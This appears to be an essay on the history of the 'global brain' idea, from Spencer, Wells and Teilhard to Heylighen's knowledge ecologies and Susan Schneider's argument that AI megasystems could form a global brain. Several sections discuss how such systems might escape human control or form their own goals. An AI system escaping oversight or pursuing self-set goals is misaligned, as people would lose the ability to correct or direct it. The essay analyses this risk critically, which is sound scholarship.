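# From political hierarchies to knowledge ecologies and a global brain, and whether such systems could escape human control

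## The claim and its history

"Global brain" is a name for the planet's network of people and information technology, viewed as a single system that learns, solves problems and makes decisions. The idea belongs to a family of theories about what holds large societies together. In some of these theories, political hierarchies, in which higher offices may command lower ones, are losing influence to knowledge ecologies. A knowledge ecology is a network of people, records and tools in which a contribution gains influence because others use it, correct it and build on it, regardless of its author's rank.

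Two claims recur in this literature. The displacement claim is that networks of shared knowledge are replacing political hierarchies. In *The Global Superorganism*, the Brussels cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2007) predicts that hierarchies will decline while a worldwide computer network grows into society's nervous system. The escape claim is that the resulting system could escape human control, meaning that people would lastingly lose the ability to set attainable goals for it, reset them and reliably achieve them. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) warns that AI services from rival companies may combine into "megasystems" that no single company or government has the capacity or authority to control.

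Either claim may be true without the other. Displacement could happen without escape if open networks of citizens and experts replaced ministries, but those citizens could still agree on a goal, change their minds and get the new result. Systems could also escape control while every ministry, army and corporation kept its chain of command, if the AI services they had all bought reacted to one another in ways that none of them could redirect. Schneider's scenario comes close to this, since her megasystems grow out of the products of firms such as Alphabet, which are hierarchies themselves. She also describes a "leashed in" global brain controlled by one organisation. If a surveillance state ran such a system, both claims would be false. She adds that a leashed system may in time develop goals of its own, so a society could pass from one of these conditions to another.

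A system without a ruler is not necessarily beyond human control. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a review of the idea's history, Heylighen writes that no individual, organisation or machine is in control of the global brain. Nobody is in control of the world's wheat trade either, yet governments tax it and restrict exports, often with roughly the effect they wanted. Schneider's warning doesn't rule out human control either, because several governments together might manage what no single one can. Evidence that states are as strong as ever would count against Heylighen's prediction but not against Schneider's warning.

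### Basic concepts

People coordinate in three basic ways, through hierarchies, markets and networks. When a flood cuts off a town, a general in a hierarchy orders drivers to bring food, and they obey because of the general's position. In a market, food prices in the town rise until the long detour is profitable for hauliers. In a network, residents mark on a shared online map who is hungry and who owns a boat, and they act on one another's entries. Actual relief work mixes all three, since soldiers read the map and hauliers sell to the army, so the displacement claim is about proportions. "Network" in this claim also has a political sense, meaning a group whose members influence one another and in which nobody is permanently subordinate (technically, a heterarchy). A company's data centres are not a network in this sense, even though cables connect them, because one board controls them all.

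A feedback loop senses a condition, compares it with a goal and acts on the difference. A thermostat reads a room's temperature, checks it against the setting and switches the boiler on or off. Heylighen treats the market as a similar control system, spread over all its buyers and sellers. A shortage of bread raises the price, and the higher price brings more bread to market. Unlike a thermostat's setting, which somebody chose, the price of bread results from millions of separate purchases, and this difference matters for questions of control. Some loops also amplify a change instead of cancelling it. In Schneider's account of social media, platforms show people emotionally charged posts because such posts keep them on the site, and data from their visits feeds the algorithms that choose what they see next.

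A complex adaptive system is a whole made of many parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Schneider lists five features, all of which rush-hour traffic illustrates. The parts adapt, as drivers learn which streets to avoid. Control is at least partly decentralised, although there may be hubs, such as a traffic control room. The system responds to disturbances, as when cars flow around an accident. It organises itself, settling into daily patterns that nobody planned. It also shows weak emergence, meaning that the whole behaves in ways that follow from its parts but are unexpected given the rules they obey. For example, a jam can form on an open road because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front.

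An AI agent is an AI program that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot that lists the trains to Lisbon, an agent can buy the ticket, notice that the train is cancelled and book another. Schneider describes "virtual offices" in which teams of language models divide up a job such as writing a scientific paper, and such teams are in ordinary use by late 2026. She uses "agential" to mean that a system acts independently and adapts, not that it has beliefs or free will. Agents matter to both claims because they can take on roles in a network that only people used to fill, and can adjust to the other members.

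### Society as an organism

Heylighen sorts the forerunners of the global brain idea into three strands. Organicism is the view of society or the planet as a living thing. Encyclopedism is the pursuit of a universal store of knowledge, and emergentism is the expectation that a higher level of consciousness will arise as human minds connect.

The comparison of a society with a body goes back at least to Aristotle, and those in power have often found it useful. Heylighen retells the story of the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed rebellious plebeians by arguing that if the hands revolt against the other organs, the whole body dies. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer used the comparison differently in his essay of January 1860, *The Social Organism*. He began with the division of labour, noting that Lancashire spun cotton, Sheffield made cutlery and Staffordshire made pottery without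 any ruler having commanded it. He concluded that societies grow and are not made. Like organisms, they start small, become more complex, develop parts that cannot live without each other, and outlast their members. Even a despot could only disturb, delay or assist this growth, whose general course was "beyond his control". Spencer gave the example of Cromwell, whose new order collapsed soon after his death. On this view, rulers never had the control over society that a later network might take from them.

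Spencer extended the comparison between societies and organisms to government and communications. He likened Parliament to a brain, because it averaged the interests of the classes as a brain averages the interests of a life, and he likened the telegraph wires beside railways to nerves running alongside arteries. But he thought that an animal's parts may rightly serve the whole only because the whole can be happy or miserable, and that this reasoning doesn't apply to a society, which has no consciousness apart from that of its citizens.

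Spencer's politics followed from that last point more than from the biology. Fordham University's introduction to an extract from his *Progress* reports that he believed society was evolving towards greater individual freedom and wanted minimal government. This resembles the later displacement claim, but gives markets and private initiative the role that later writers gave shared knowledge. His analogy between society and an organism, however, favours central control. The 1860 essay compares feudal lords coming under a chief directing centre to the scattered nerve clusters of lower animals giving way to a dominant one in the head. People can use the analogy to justify whichever political system they prefer, as critics have noticed. According to Heylighen, Marxists rejected organicism because it hid conflict between classes, and advocates of laissez-faire because it reduced individuals to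 cells of a collective. Its vocabulary of functions survived, and in 1978 the systems theorist James Grier Miller turned it into a general theory of living systems, from cells to international bodies.

### The universal encyclopaedia and its critic

The great model for encyclopedism is the *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert (1751–1772). By the end of the nineteenth century there was too much knowledge for any set of volumes, and the Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of what is now information science, designed a system of linked documents to organise it. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could read a chosen passage from an armchair on an individual screen. This strand contributed the idea of an external memory open to all, which the World Wide Web (1991) and Wikipedia (2001) later realised in part. As Heylighen presents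 it, Otlet's scheme concerns access to knowledge and includes no forecast about who will govern.

In *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1938) proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia, with boards of editors who would select and revise extracts from the best authorities. He thought the world already had much of the knowledge it needed, but that this knowledge was scattered among specialists, out of reach of the people who made decisions. His examples were the statesmen at Versailles and President Roosevelt, who asked the American universities for guidance and found nothing ready. The encyclopaedia might take the form of a network, with copies in several places, and microfilm would bring its documents to any student's desk. Wells wanted science to rule, but not through a government of professors, because he thought specialists would probably do no better in charge than office clerks in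 a burning hotel.

Wells thought the encyclopaedia would spread round the globe like a nervous system, "informing without pressure or propaganda, directing without tyranny". Those who held power would not easily realise its significance, because it would not challenge them directly, but in the end it must greatly influence them. He expected the eventual result to be a federal world state with authority over aviation, communications, natural resources and money. He therefore forecast only a partial displacement of political hierarchies, in which dictators and sovereign nations would go but a government guided by shared knowledge would remain. His view was nearly the reverse of the modern worry that such systems could escape human control. He thought change was already out of control under both the dictators and the democracies, and that the world brain was the way to bring it under control.

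The weak point of Wells's scheme is the editing. Wells warned against an "improvised knowledge dictatorship", but he also wanted an intellectual authority strong enough to direct collective life, and he gave its editors the task of telling myth from fact. In *H.G. Wells's Idea of a World Brain*, the information scientist W. Boyd Rayward (1999) found suggestions of social repression and control in the scheme that "must give us pause".

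George Orwell objected on different grounds in *Wells, Hitler and the World State* (1941). He wrote that it was useless to show that a world state was desirable when none of the five great military powers would submit to one. He argued that patriotism, leader-worship and religious belief moved people, and that sensible men had no power. Nor did he think knowledge favoured freedom, since Nazi Germany had order, planning, aeroplanes and state support for science, and used them to serve ideas "appropriate to the Stone Age". Orwell granted that a planned society with scientists in control would probably come sooner or later, but he rejected the belief that it was near and that science favoured it. His novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) imagines a party with a monopoly on truth. This fear contradicts the displacement claim, because the systems that manage knowledge strengthen the hierarchy. It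 also differs from the fear that such systems will escape human control, because the party's subjects lose control of their lives to other people.

### Higher levels of organisation

Emergentism began with the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He used the word "noosphere" for a thinking layer that develops on top of the biosphere. *What is the Noosphere?* (Vidal, 2021) traces the word to an unpublished essay that Teilhard dated 6 May 1923. The mathematician Édouard Le Roy put it into print in 1928, and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky adopted it in a purely materialist sense. Teilhard held that evolution increases complexity and consciousness together, and that a web of economic and psychic ties was drawing humanity into a single collective mind. His main works appeared only after his death in 1955, because the Vatican had suppressed them. Julian Huxley, who introduced the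 English edition of *The Phenomenon of Man*, complained that "noosphere" might mean either human beings and their relations or the systems of thought in which they live.

The physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in *The Awakening Earth: The Global Brain* (1982), where he looked to meditation and similar practices to bring people into closer harmony. He and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that a new level of organisation tends to appear at a scale of about ten billion units, which they took to be the number of neurons in a brain and, soon, the number of people on Earth. Heylighen replies that the brain is now thought to have closer to a hundred billion neurons, and that the argument was only a rough analogy. A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't explain why or how connected people would form a mind. Teilhard and Russell forecast a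 union of minds, which is not by itself a forecast about political institutions.

The computer scientist Valentin Turchin had already proposed a mechanism, the metasystem transition, in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), a title he chose in tribute to Teilhard. In a metasystem transition, a new level of control and cognition evolves above systems that used to act separately, so that they become parts of a larger whole. Single cells went through one when they joined into multicellular organisms. Turchin predicted another, in which people would form a global superbeing by connecting their nervous systems directly.

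Such transitions are rare. Heylighen explains that a cooperating group must first deal with free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing. With the social scientist Donald Campbell, he proposed that shared culture can do this, because the majority in a close-knit group presses deviants to conform and groups with cooperative rules outcompete the rest. John Stewart, an Australian writer on evolution, gave rulers a larger role. In his account, a warlord who seizes a community to exploit it learns that he needs it to thrive if he is to hold off his rivals, so he builds institutions that restrain cheating. The concept of a metasystem transition does not by itself favour networks, as the displacement claim does, because the level of control it adds may be a custom that everybody enforces or a state with police and courts. Vidal judges that the planetary transition has not got very far.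 He went through Miller's list of the functions of a living system and found that the Earth has a good clock, in satellite navigation, but almost nothing that could count as a "decider".

Turchin founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, who joined him in 1989, and Heylighen, who followed in 1990. In 1996 Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel set up the Global Brain Group, which brought in Russell, Mayer-Kress and most of the others then working on the subject. The Brussels researchers wanted working models rather than metaphors, and that same year Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms for a web that learns from its users. When many readers follow the same sequence of links, the system strengthens the sequence and eventually replaces it with one direct link, much as connections between neurons strengthen with use. The 2007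 paper made the political prediction that hierarchies would decline. It also responded to fears of a totalitarian superorganism, with Heylighen expecting more freedom and diversity instead.

Schneider considers this older global brain hypothesis utopian because its proponents did not foresee misaligned AI, cybersecurity threats or social media bubbles. She suspects Orwell may have been closer to the truth than Wells. In a text she finished in January 2025, she judged a global brain likely within five to ten years if current trends continued. Her argument for that timeline does not require any hierarchy to decline.

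## What a knowledge ecology is

If hierarchies decline as Heylighen predicts, something else has to take over their work of finding out what is true and deciding what to do about it. The proposed successor is the knowledge ecology, a network in which people gain influence when others use their contributions, rather than through rank. Its members need a shared record, such as a set of journals or a code repository, and must be able to respond to or change what is in it. A factory suggestion box doesn't qualify, because workers can't see one another's suggestions and only the manager chooses which ones to act on.

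### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "knowledge ecology" spread through management consulting in the 1990s. In *Knowledge Ecology global collaboration*, Walhus (1997) forwarded an invitation to an online forum for a week of joint work under that name, partly at a conference in Israel and partly on the web. The hosts were Arian Ward and George Pór, the founder of a consultants' network called Community Intelligence Labs. By September 1998, according to C2 Wiki's *Knowledge Ecology Network*, a group under that name was starting the second phase of its work.

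The idea predates the consultants, since Gaines and Shaw (1983), in *Is there a knowledge environment?*, described "ecology of knowledge" as a recent term and cited a 1981 paper by Aristide Esser for it. They had once asked an audience to imagine a computer library that kept acquiring knowledge after humans were gone, and had to assure a listener that they weren't recommending this. They thought it useful to treat knowledge as a separate world, because people more readily see the dangers of something they made once they stop assuming they control it.

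Pór had companies in mind when he defined knowledge ecology in *Nurturing Systemic Wisdom Through Knowledge Ecology* (*The Systems Thinker*, October 2000). He wrote that the simplest knowledge ecosystem is a network of conversations that feeds stores of recorded knowledge and draws on them. He contrasted this with "knowledge management", which captures what employees know and files it in databases. He argued that staff seldom consult a database whose entries have lost their context, and that a firm whose employees hide their failed experiments will repeat them.

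Every member was to contribute as an equal, but management was to bring this about through mission statements and rewards. In 2001, in the business-school magazine *BizEd*, Pór urged managers to give up command and control and become coaches. The owners would still decide what the company made and whom it employed, so the original knowledge ecology was a better way to run a hierarchy. Pór also looked beyond companies. In *Designing for the Emergence of a Global-scale Collective Intelligence* (Pór, 2001), a paper he presented that July at a Brussels workshop on the global brain, he called for joint research on a collective intelligence that the web would make possible.

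The biological metaphor adds less than Pór hoped, because a network may fit the definition of a knowledge ecology and still be unstable or unfair. Pór wrote that knowledge ecosystems regulate themselves and that diversity makes them robust, as it does in nature. But in *Information in the ecosystem*, Norris and Suomela (2017) report that the evidence on whether biodiversity brings stability is mixed, and that ecologists have abandoned the belief that an ecosystem matures towards one stable state. They also complain that people who speak of an "information ecosystem" rarely ask who is competing in it and who loses.

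### Markets, bureaucracies and justice between knowledges

A market, too, draws on knowledge that nobody holds as a whole. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the ground that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about passing local facts, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. A central board can't get such facts from statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people respond to such facts anyway. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, without needing to know which happened.

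In a knowledge ecology, the reasons behind a result matter. A chemist who reads that a colleague's reaction failed needs to know how it failed before she can correct the result or build on it. Money matters less than in a market, where a rich buyer's mistake moves the price more than a poor buyer's sound judgement. Hayek also conceded that his argument was weaker for scientific knowledge, because well-chosen experts might have the best knowledge available, though somebody would still have to choose them. His case for markets therefore does not automatically apply to knowledge ecologies.

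An expert bureaucracy gathers specialists and ranks their findings by the position of whoever approves them. Suppose a junior chemist at a food safety agency finds that a preservative is harmful. The finding becomes the agency's view when the head of department signs it. In a knowledge ecology, it would gain weight as other laboratories repeated the test and got the same result, whether or not the department head approved it. However, the agency can reach a view quickly, and the public knows whom to blame if it is wrong.

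The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses a similar term, "ecology of knowledges", for an idea about justice. In *Beyond Abyssal Thinking*, Santos (2007) argues that modern Western thought draws a line through the world and treats what lies beyond it as nonexistent. He holds that global social justice requires justice between ways of knowing. In *Ecologies of Knowledge*, Santos (2014) wants to admit chiefly non-scientific knowledge, which comes from practice, local experience and subordinate groups. The two notions can conflict. Wikipedia's rules require published sources, so an editor may delete what a fishing village knows about its own waters if nobody has published it. Such a deletion is ordinary correction in a knowledge ecology but may be an injustice by Santos's standard.

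### Coordination without a coordinator

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the argument for science that Hayek had made for markets. In *The Republic of Science* (1962) he imagined people assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes some of the pieces and works alone, they achieve almost nothing. If one person directs all the others, the group can do no more than that person could alone. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone places a piece, the rest can see what has become possible next. Scientists adjust to one another's published results in the same way. Polanyi accepted that science has authority, since referees reject papers and senior scientists control posts. But he held that scientists exercise this authority over one another, each judging work in neighbouring fields, with nobody above them all.

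Biologists who studied termites called this kind of coordination stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared medium. Heylighen's 2026 essay *Collective Thinking* describes it as a cycle in which an action leaves a trace, the trace prompts another action, and that action changes the trace. A termite drops a little mud, other termites tend to add mud where they find some, and columns and arches rise although no termite has a plan. Ants that find food lay a scent trail on the way home, and other ants prefer the stronger trails. Once the food runs out, the trail to it evaporates, so the colony loses information it no longer needs.

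The traces people leave can hold finished work, such as a theory or a piece of code, or mark work still to do. An open question at the end of a paper or a bug report on a software site attracts people with the right skills, even if they don't know the person who wrote it.

In *Coase's Penguin* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler asked why anybody would produce software or an encyclopaedia in this way when firms already made both. He named the practice "peer production" and argued that people know their own talents and interests better than a manager does, and pick tasks accordingly. For this to work, a project must divide into parts that people can do separately. Some of the parts must be small enough for a volunteer to finish in a spare evening, and combining the parts must take little effort.

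Many of these projects also give everyone a legal right to copy the whole project and leave, which programmers call forking. Open-source licences grant this right for code, and Wikipedia's licence grants it for text. In 2002 contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia who feared that it would carry advertising copied its articles and founded a rival, *Enciclopedia Libre*. A leader can influence followers who are able to do this, but can hardly command them. The right gives contributors less power than it seems to, though, because copying the text doesn't bring its readers along.

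### One article, from draft to settled text

An invented but ordinary Wikipedia article, on a stone bridge in a small town, illustrates the steps. A resident writes four sentences, one of which dates the bridge to 1420, and gives no source. A volunteer who checks new pages decides the subject deserves an article and inserts the marker "citation needed" after the date. The marker works like the ants' scent. A history student who has never met either of them sees the marker, finds a county survey that gives 1452, changes the date and cites the survey. An engineer adds a paragraph on the arches, and somebody else puts the paragraphs in order.

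Then the resident changes the date back. The student has put the article on her watchlist, which shows her every change, and she restores 1452 with one click, because the site keeps all earlier versions. The resident undoes her edit again. Editors may not undo others' work on a page more than three times in a day, and an administrator can block those who do, so the two move their argument to the article's discussion page. A third editor, who owns a history of the county's roads, reads there that masons began the bridge in 1420 and finished it in 1452. The article now gives both dates with their sources. Over time, people make fewer edits, mostly to fix punctuation or add better photographs. Anyone can still change the text, but few people find a change that others would keep.

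Nobody planned the article, and the resident's standing in the town made no difference. But the process depended on more than traces. Earlier editors had written the rules on sources and reversals, and administrators had powers that the student lacked. In many wikis, such power becomes concentrated among long-serving editors. It also helped that the dispute was about a fact, because there was a record to find and the editors could print both dates when both turned out to be right.

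### The Noosphere Lab trial

Wikipedia articles settle over months or years. In 2026 Heylighen and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel tested whether the same process could work within an hour. About thirty people, some in the room and some online, edited a shared Google document at the same time. They were anonymous and had no leader or assigned tasks. Anyone could add, move, rewrite or delete anything, subject only to some broad guidelines.

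One task was to write a story, with no theme, characters or plot given in advance. Fragments appeared all over the document, characters came and went, and participants struggled to keep track of the whole. Some began to remove contradictions and connect the pieces, and by the end of the hour the group had a story called *The Museum of Unfinished*. Heylighen leaves it to readers to judge whether it is engaging. The other task, a discussion paper on the power of stigmergy for collective thinking, went more easily. Participants chose the sections that suited them, such as definitions, limitations or applications. The draft contained many ideas, but also repetitions, gaps and terms whose meaning changed between sections.

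Heylighen concludes, like Benkler, that this way of working suits tasks that divide into fairly independent parts. But the trial can't show that divisibility made the difference, because the discussion paper drew on ideas that participants had developed while preparing for the event, whereas the story started from nothing. He also concludes that correcting and deleting matter as much as adding, and that anonymity made people more willing to change a stranger's text. Both conclusions are plausible, but they rest on the organisers' impressions of a single event, with no comparison group working under an editor and no scoring of the results. The organisers had also chosen the tasks, the medium and the time limit, so the group was leaderless only within the limits they set. Heylighen opened copies of both texts for slower editing afterwards and planned to write up the results for a journal.

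### Society as an ecology of cognitive systems

Veitas and Weinbaum (2016), in *Living Cognitive Society*, extend the ecological picture from single projects to the whole of society. They describe society as an ecology of cognitive systems, meaning units with some autonomy and identity that make sense of their surroundings and act accordingly. People, families, companies and states all count. Each embodies a worldview, which a person expresses in values, a company in by-laws and a state in laws. Nicolas Bourbaki, the invented mathematician under whose name a group of real ones published, also counts as a cognitive system. So would a "decentralized autonomous organization", a network of software agents that runs a business and gives people the tasks it can't compute.

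These units form through integration, in which some members start to coordinate more closely with one another than with outsiders, until they become a recognisable new unit. They dissolve through disintegration, as that coordination weakens and the boundary disappears. Communication technology speeds up both processes, so command hierarchies increasingly become temporary "islands of stability". Veitas and Weinbaum therefore see little use in preserving fixed institutions or adding a world government above them. They propose "distributed social governance", which would focus on how groups form, coordinate and dissolve. For flood control, this might mean replacing a permanent river authority with standing rules on who may call the towns along a river together, how the towns pool their measurements and when their joint body disbands. Veitas and Weinbaum do not go into such detail. They admit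 that the system they propose is difficult to imagine, and leave it to future research.

Their evidence that hierarchies are temporary is thin. They compare society to a long-exposure photograph, from which moving cars and people vanish. But everything vanishes if the exposure is long enough. A tax office that lasts 150 years may look temporary to a historian, but it is permanent for the people who pay it. They also count armies and companies as members of the ecology, though they concede that these are mostly hierarchical. Society could therefore be an ecology in their sense even if no hierarchy lost any power, so calling it one is weaker evidence that hierarchies are being displaced than their wording suggests.

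### Hard cases

A military intelligence service such as the US National Security Agency is not a knowledge ecology as a whole, although it may contain small ones. Its analysts correct and build on one another's reports, and American agencies have run an internal wiki, Intellipedia, since the mid-2000s. But commanders set the questions, only people with the right clearance may read the answers, and a senior officer approves the assessment that reaches the government. Leaving with a copy is a crime, and when Edward Snowden took files from the agency in 2013, the United States charged him under the Espionage Act. Veitas and Weinbaum see his case as evidence of how much power individuals have gained against a state agency.

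A social media feed has the opposite features. Almost anyone can post, and rank in an office counts for little. But posts gain influence through attention, which is a poor guide to whether they are useful. A million people sharing a rumour doesn't show that it is true. Users can reply to a false rumour but can't edit it, and the company's ranking software may show the reply to far fewer people. The feed is a network but not a knowledge ecology. Some additions bring it closer to one. On X, for example, users can attach notes to misleading posts, and a note appears only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

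The hardest case is a scientific field in which a few journals decide whose work counts. Heylighen writes that no final authority decides what is true in science, but in a field with three important journals, the editors come close to having that authority, at least for a young researcher who needs a job. A useful test is what happens when an unknown author finds an error in a famous professor's paper. The field is a knowledge ecology with strict gatekeepers, as Polanyi would have expected, if the journals print the correction and colleagues stop relying on the result, but it is closer to an expert bureaucracy if the correction can appear only where nobody reads it. Most fields are probably in between, and a field can move towards either without changing its formal rules.

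### What a state has that a knowledge ecology lacks

Suppose the town has to choose between repairing its old bridge and replacing it. The residents could write an excellent shared document on traffic, costs and heritage and keep improving it for years, but eventually somebody has to sign a contract, and the decision has to bind the residents who argued against it. Wikipedia's editors could print two dates side by side, but the town can't carry out both plans, and residents who lose the argument can't start their own copy of the town, as editors could with the encyclopedia. A state can settle the matter because its law gives a council or court the final decision.

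Enforcement is the next difficulty. Wikipedia's administrators can ban a person from editing, and scientists can retract a paper and shun its author. Such penalties hurt people who want to belong, but the owner of a factory that poisons the river can ignore them. Heylighen wrote in a 2008 paper that growing flows of goods and information across borders call for agreed rules and mechanisms to enforce them. P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain* quotes the paper through a commentary by Cadell Last, another writer on the global brain. Last objects that the flows grow more or less by themselves, while people have to argue about the institutions and decide on them, and he saw almost no sign that they were doing so.

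A knowledge ecology also can't collect taxes. Wikipedia runs on donations and the unpaid work of volunteers, who choose subjects they enjoy. Few people would volunteer to maintain a sewage works. Much of science depends on government grants funded by taxes, so a society that stopped collecting taxes would have to find another way to pay its scientists.

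## What a global brain is, and whether one exists

A knowledge ecology can produce an excellent report on a town's bridge but can't decide to rebuild it. A brain both learns about the world and chooses what to do, so anyone who thinks the planet has a brain, or soon will, has to explain what does the choosing. Heylighen thinks it is all of humanity together with its information technology, while Schneider thinks it is a highly capable AI system of global reach. Both use the term "global brain", but they mean different things by it, and either could exist without the other.

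### Everybody and their machines

*The Global Brain FAQ* (Heylighen, 2000), on Principia Cybernetica Web, includes all people and their computers in the global brain, as does *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017). The FAQ also uses the term in a narrow sense, for only the algorithms that make the web more intelligent. Heylighen's claim that the global brain can't force anyone to do anything holds only in this narrow sense, in which it just gives advice. In the wide sense, it includes the world's population, which can adopt laws that people have to obey.

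Heylighen adapted James Grier Miller's list of the functions of living systems to compare this network with a nervous system. The list describes functions rather than organs, so several parts of society may share one function. In a cholera outbreak, the sensors are the doctors who report cases. Hospital records and libraries are the memory of earlier outbreaks. The associator forms new connections, as when a scientist links the cases to one well. The decider, which chooses a response, may be a health ministry or thousands of households that stop drinking the water. The effectors are the engineers who close the well. Heylighen also lists a decoder, which works out what the reports mean, and channels, which carry messages between the other parts.

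In 2007 Heylighen thought that computer networks already did much of the work of memory and communication, but only a little of the sensing and acting. He expected association and decision to be the hardest to automate. He gave the example of a program that would find the best offer for a product and then order it, which AI agents can now do, but this is far from making decisions for the whole planet. Heylighen names governments, markets and voters as society's deciders, and their decisions often conflict. That fits with Vidal finding little that could count as a decider for the Earth.

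The list is also easy to satisfy. A medieval kingdom met it with scouts, archives, scholars, a king and soldiers. Heylighen accepts this, and allows that a global brain could exist without information technology, though it might need decades to develop a new idea. By his definition, a global brain of some sort has existed for as long as people on different continents have exchanged ideas. People can still dispute how fast and how well it works.

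### A web that learns

Heylighen's group built a working model of one function, the associator. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) describes a web of 150 pages, one for each of 150 very common English nouns. Every page could link to every other, and the links began with small random strengths. A visitor saw a noun and the ten words most strongly linked to it, clicked on the best association, then repeated this on the next page.

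Whenever a visitor went from page A to page B, the strength of the link from A to B increased by 1. If the visitor went on to page C, a shortcut from A to C gained 0.5. In the second of two experiments, the link from B back to A also gained 0.3.

Suppose there are four pages, on floods, river levels, sandbags and Noah's Ark. The flood page links to river levels and to the Ark, the river page links to sandbags, and each link has a strength of 2. Ten readers then go from floods to river levels and on to sandbags.

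| Link | Strength at the start | Gain per reader | Strength after ten readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods to river levels | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| River levels to sandbags | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Floods to sandbags | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| River levels to floods | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Sandbags to river levels | 0 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Floods to Noah's Ark | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the flood page has room for only two links, the shortcut to sandbags replaces the link to the Ark after the fifth reader. Later readers can click the shortcut directly, and each click adds a full point.

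A search program can use these strengths to answer a vague question. It activates the pages the user names and lets the activation spread along their links. Bollen (1998) explains in *Finding words through spreading activation* that a page receives the sum of the activation arriving over its incoming links, with each contribution proportional to the strength of the link. In symbols, a page *j* receives Σ *a*(*i*) × *w*(*i*, *j*), where *a*(*i*) is the activation of page *i* and *w*(*i*, *j*) is the strength of the link from *i* to *j*. If a user names floods and river levels, each with an activation of 1, the sandbags page receives 5 + 12 = 17 and the Ark page receives 2. The program suggests sandbags, although the user never typed the word. In the network of nouns, "paper" and "education" together led to "book".

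More than 600 people took part in each experiment, and on average they stopped after about ten clicks. The random list for "mind" had begun with "table" and "order". After 4,200 clicks across the network, it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The two experiments started from different random strengths and had different visitors, yet the groups of related words they produced overlapped by 76 per cent. Bollen and Heylighen didn't regard two trials as conclusive. They also found that pages with many incoming links drew ever more visitors, while other pages got few, so their links improved little. In the first experiment, almost every path ended in the same cluster of words. The reverse links reduced this problem by giving visitors a way out.

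Clicks show what people associate, including many things that have no real connection. If enough readers go from a page on vaccines to one on autism, the rules will link the two. Bollen and Heylighen suggested strengthening a link only when the reader stays on the new page long enough, but a false story can hold a reader's attention as well as a true one. Unlike a knowledge ecology, a learning web therefore lacks people who check and correct contributions.

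The web as a whole did not adopt such rules either. Heylighen foresaw in 2000 that it would be hard to get thousands of separate servers to use a common standard. He thought one huge database of everybody's browsing would be easier to build, but would fit badly with a network that nobody controls and would probably be only a short-term solution. Companies such as Amazon and Google keep databases of this kind, and their recommendation systems are the closest things to a learning web today.

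### An AI system of global reach

Schneider starts from companies like these and defines a global brain as a "hyperintelligent" artificial system. "Hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligence, which is AI that outdoes people in every respect, and what she calls savant systems, which have general abilities and far exceed people in some ways but have serious defects in others. Her example of savant systems is language models.

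Schneider lists five features of a global brain. It is a complex adaptive system, and it draws on a large amount of the internet's content. It has many of the capacities of a human brain, such as attention, prediction, memory and the ability to recognise faces. It includes "nodes", which may be data centres, cameras, positioning systems or human users. Finally, either it forms goals and pursues them independently, or an organisation controls it.

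A global brain is "leashed" if an organisation controls it and autonomous if it forms its own goals. Schneider allows for mixtures, such as a system that an army directs as a whole while some of the system's parts fight off intruders on their own. A leashed global brain could still be harmful, for example if a surveillance state ran it, and an autonomous one might have harmless goals.

Schneider's fifth feature excludes some networks that might be just as hard to control as a global brain. For example, the services of rival companies could react to one another in ways that nobody controls and that serve no goal, as traders do in a stock market crash. Such a network would still be part of Heylighen's global brain, which includes everything that people and their technology do together. Because people are part of it, Heylighen's global brain would still exist if every AI system stopped tomorrow,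 though it would be slower and less capable, while Schneider's would no longer exist.

### The Global Brain Argument

Schneider presented her argument in lectures in Lisbon in June 2024. The journal issue that contains the paper bears the date November 2024, but she finished the text on 19 January 2025, and Schneider's publisher released it on 20 January 2026. Her five-to-ten-year forecast should therefore run from the beginning of 2025, which puts a global brain between 2030 and 2035. The argument has four premises:

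- **P1.** AI keeps getting smarter until one or more hyperintelligent AIs exist.
- **P2.** At least one of them is a global brain system. It has an extensive and integrated presence on the internet worldwide, it is a complex adaptive system, and it includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
- **P3.** People become "d-nodes", or dynamical nodes, in such a system, which means that they send it information and also receive feedback from it.
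- **P4.** If P1 to P3 are true, these "wired in" people become part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that wired-in people become part of a global brain.

P1 is true because Schneider sets a low standard for hyperintelligence. A model that writes a ten-page paper in seconds meets it even if it invents some of the references. Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4, and later models are far more capable. But P1 could be true whether or not any of these systems forms a planetary whole.

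Schneider regards P2 as unsettled. Her evidence for it is mostly that companies and governments have incentives to link their systems. Customers like a car that works with their phone, and a police state wants to match faces on its cameras with voices on its recordings. Alphabet's services already share data and models and adapt to one another, and by her figure Google handles about 92 per cent of searches. But she can't observe the capacities of secret systems, including any "shadow megasystems" that governments may run on data from public ones. Since one app can belong to several networks, even specialists may be unable to tell where a network ends.

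These are good reasons for doubt, but they also make P2 hard to refute, because anyone who fails to find a global brain may have missed it. Schneider does not say how much integration is enough and, for lack of space, does not discuss how to measure it. Without a threshold, people could still disagree in 2035 about whether her forecast had come true. One possible test is to disconnect a service from the rest and see how much changes. If a company's maps, mail and search worked almost as well apart as together, they would be separate products with a common owner.

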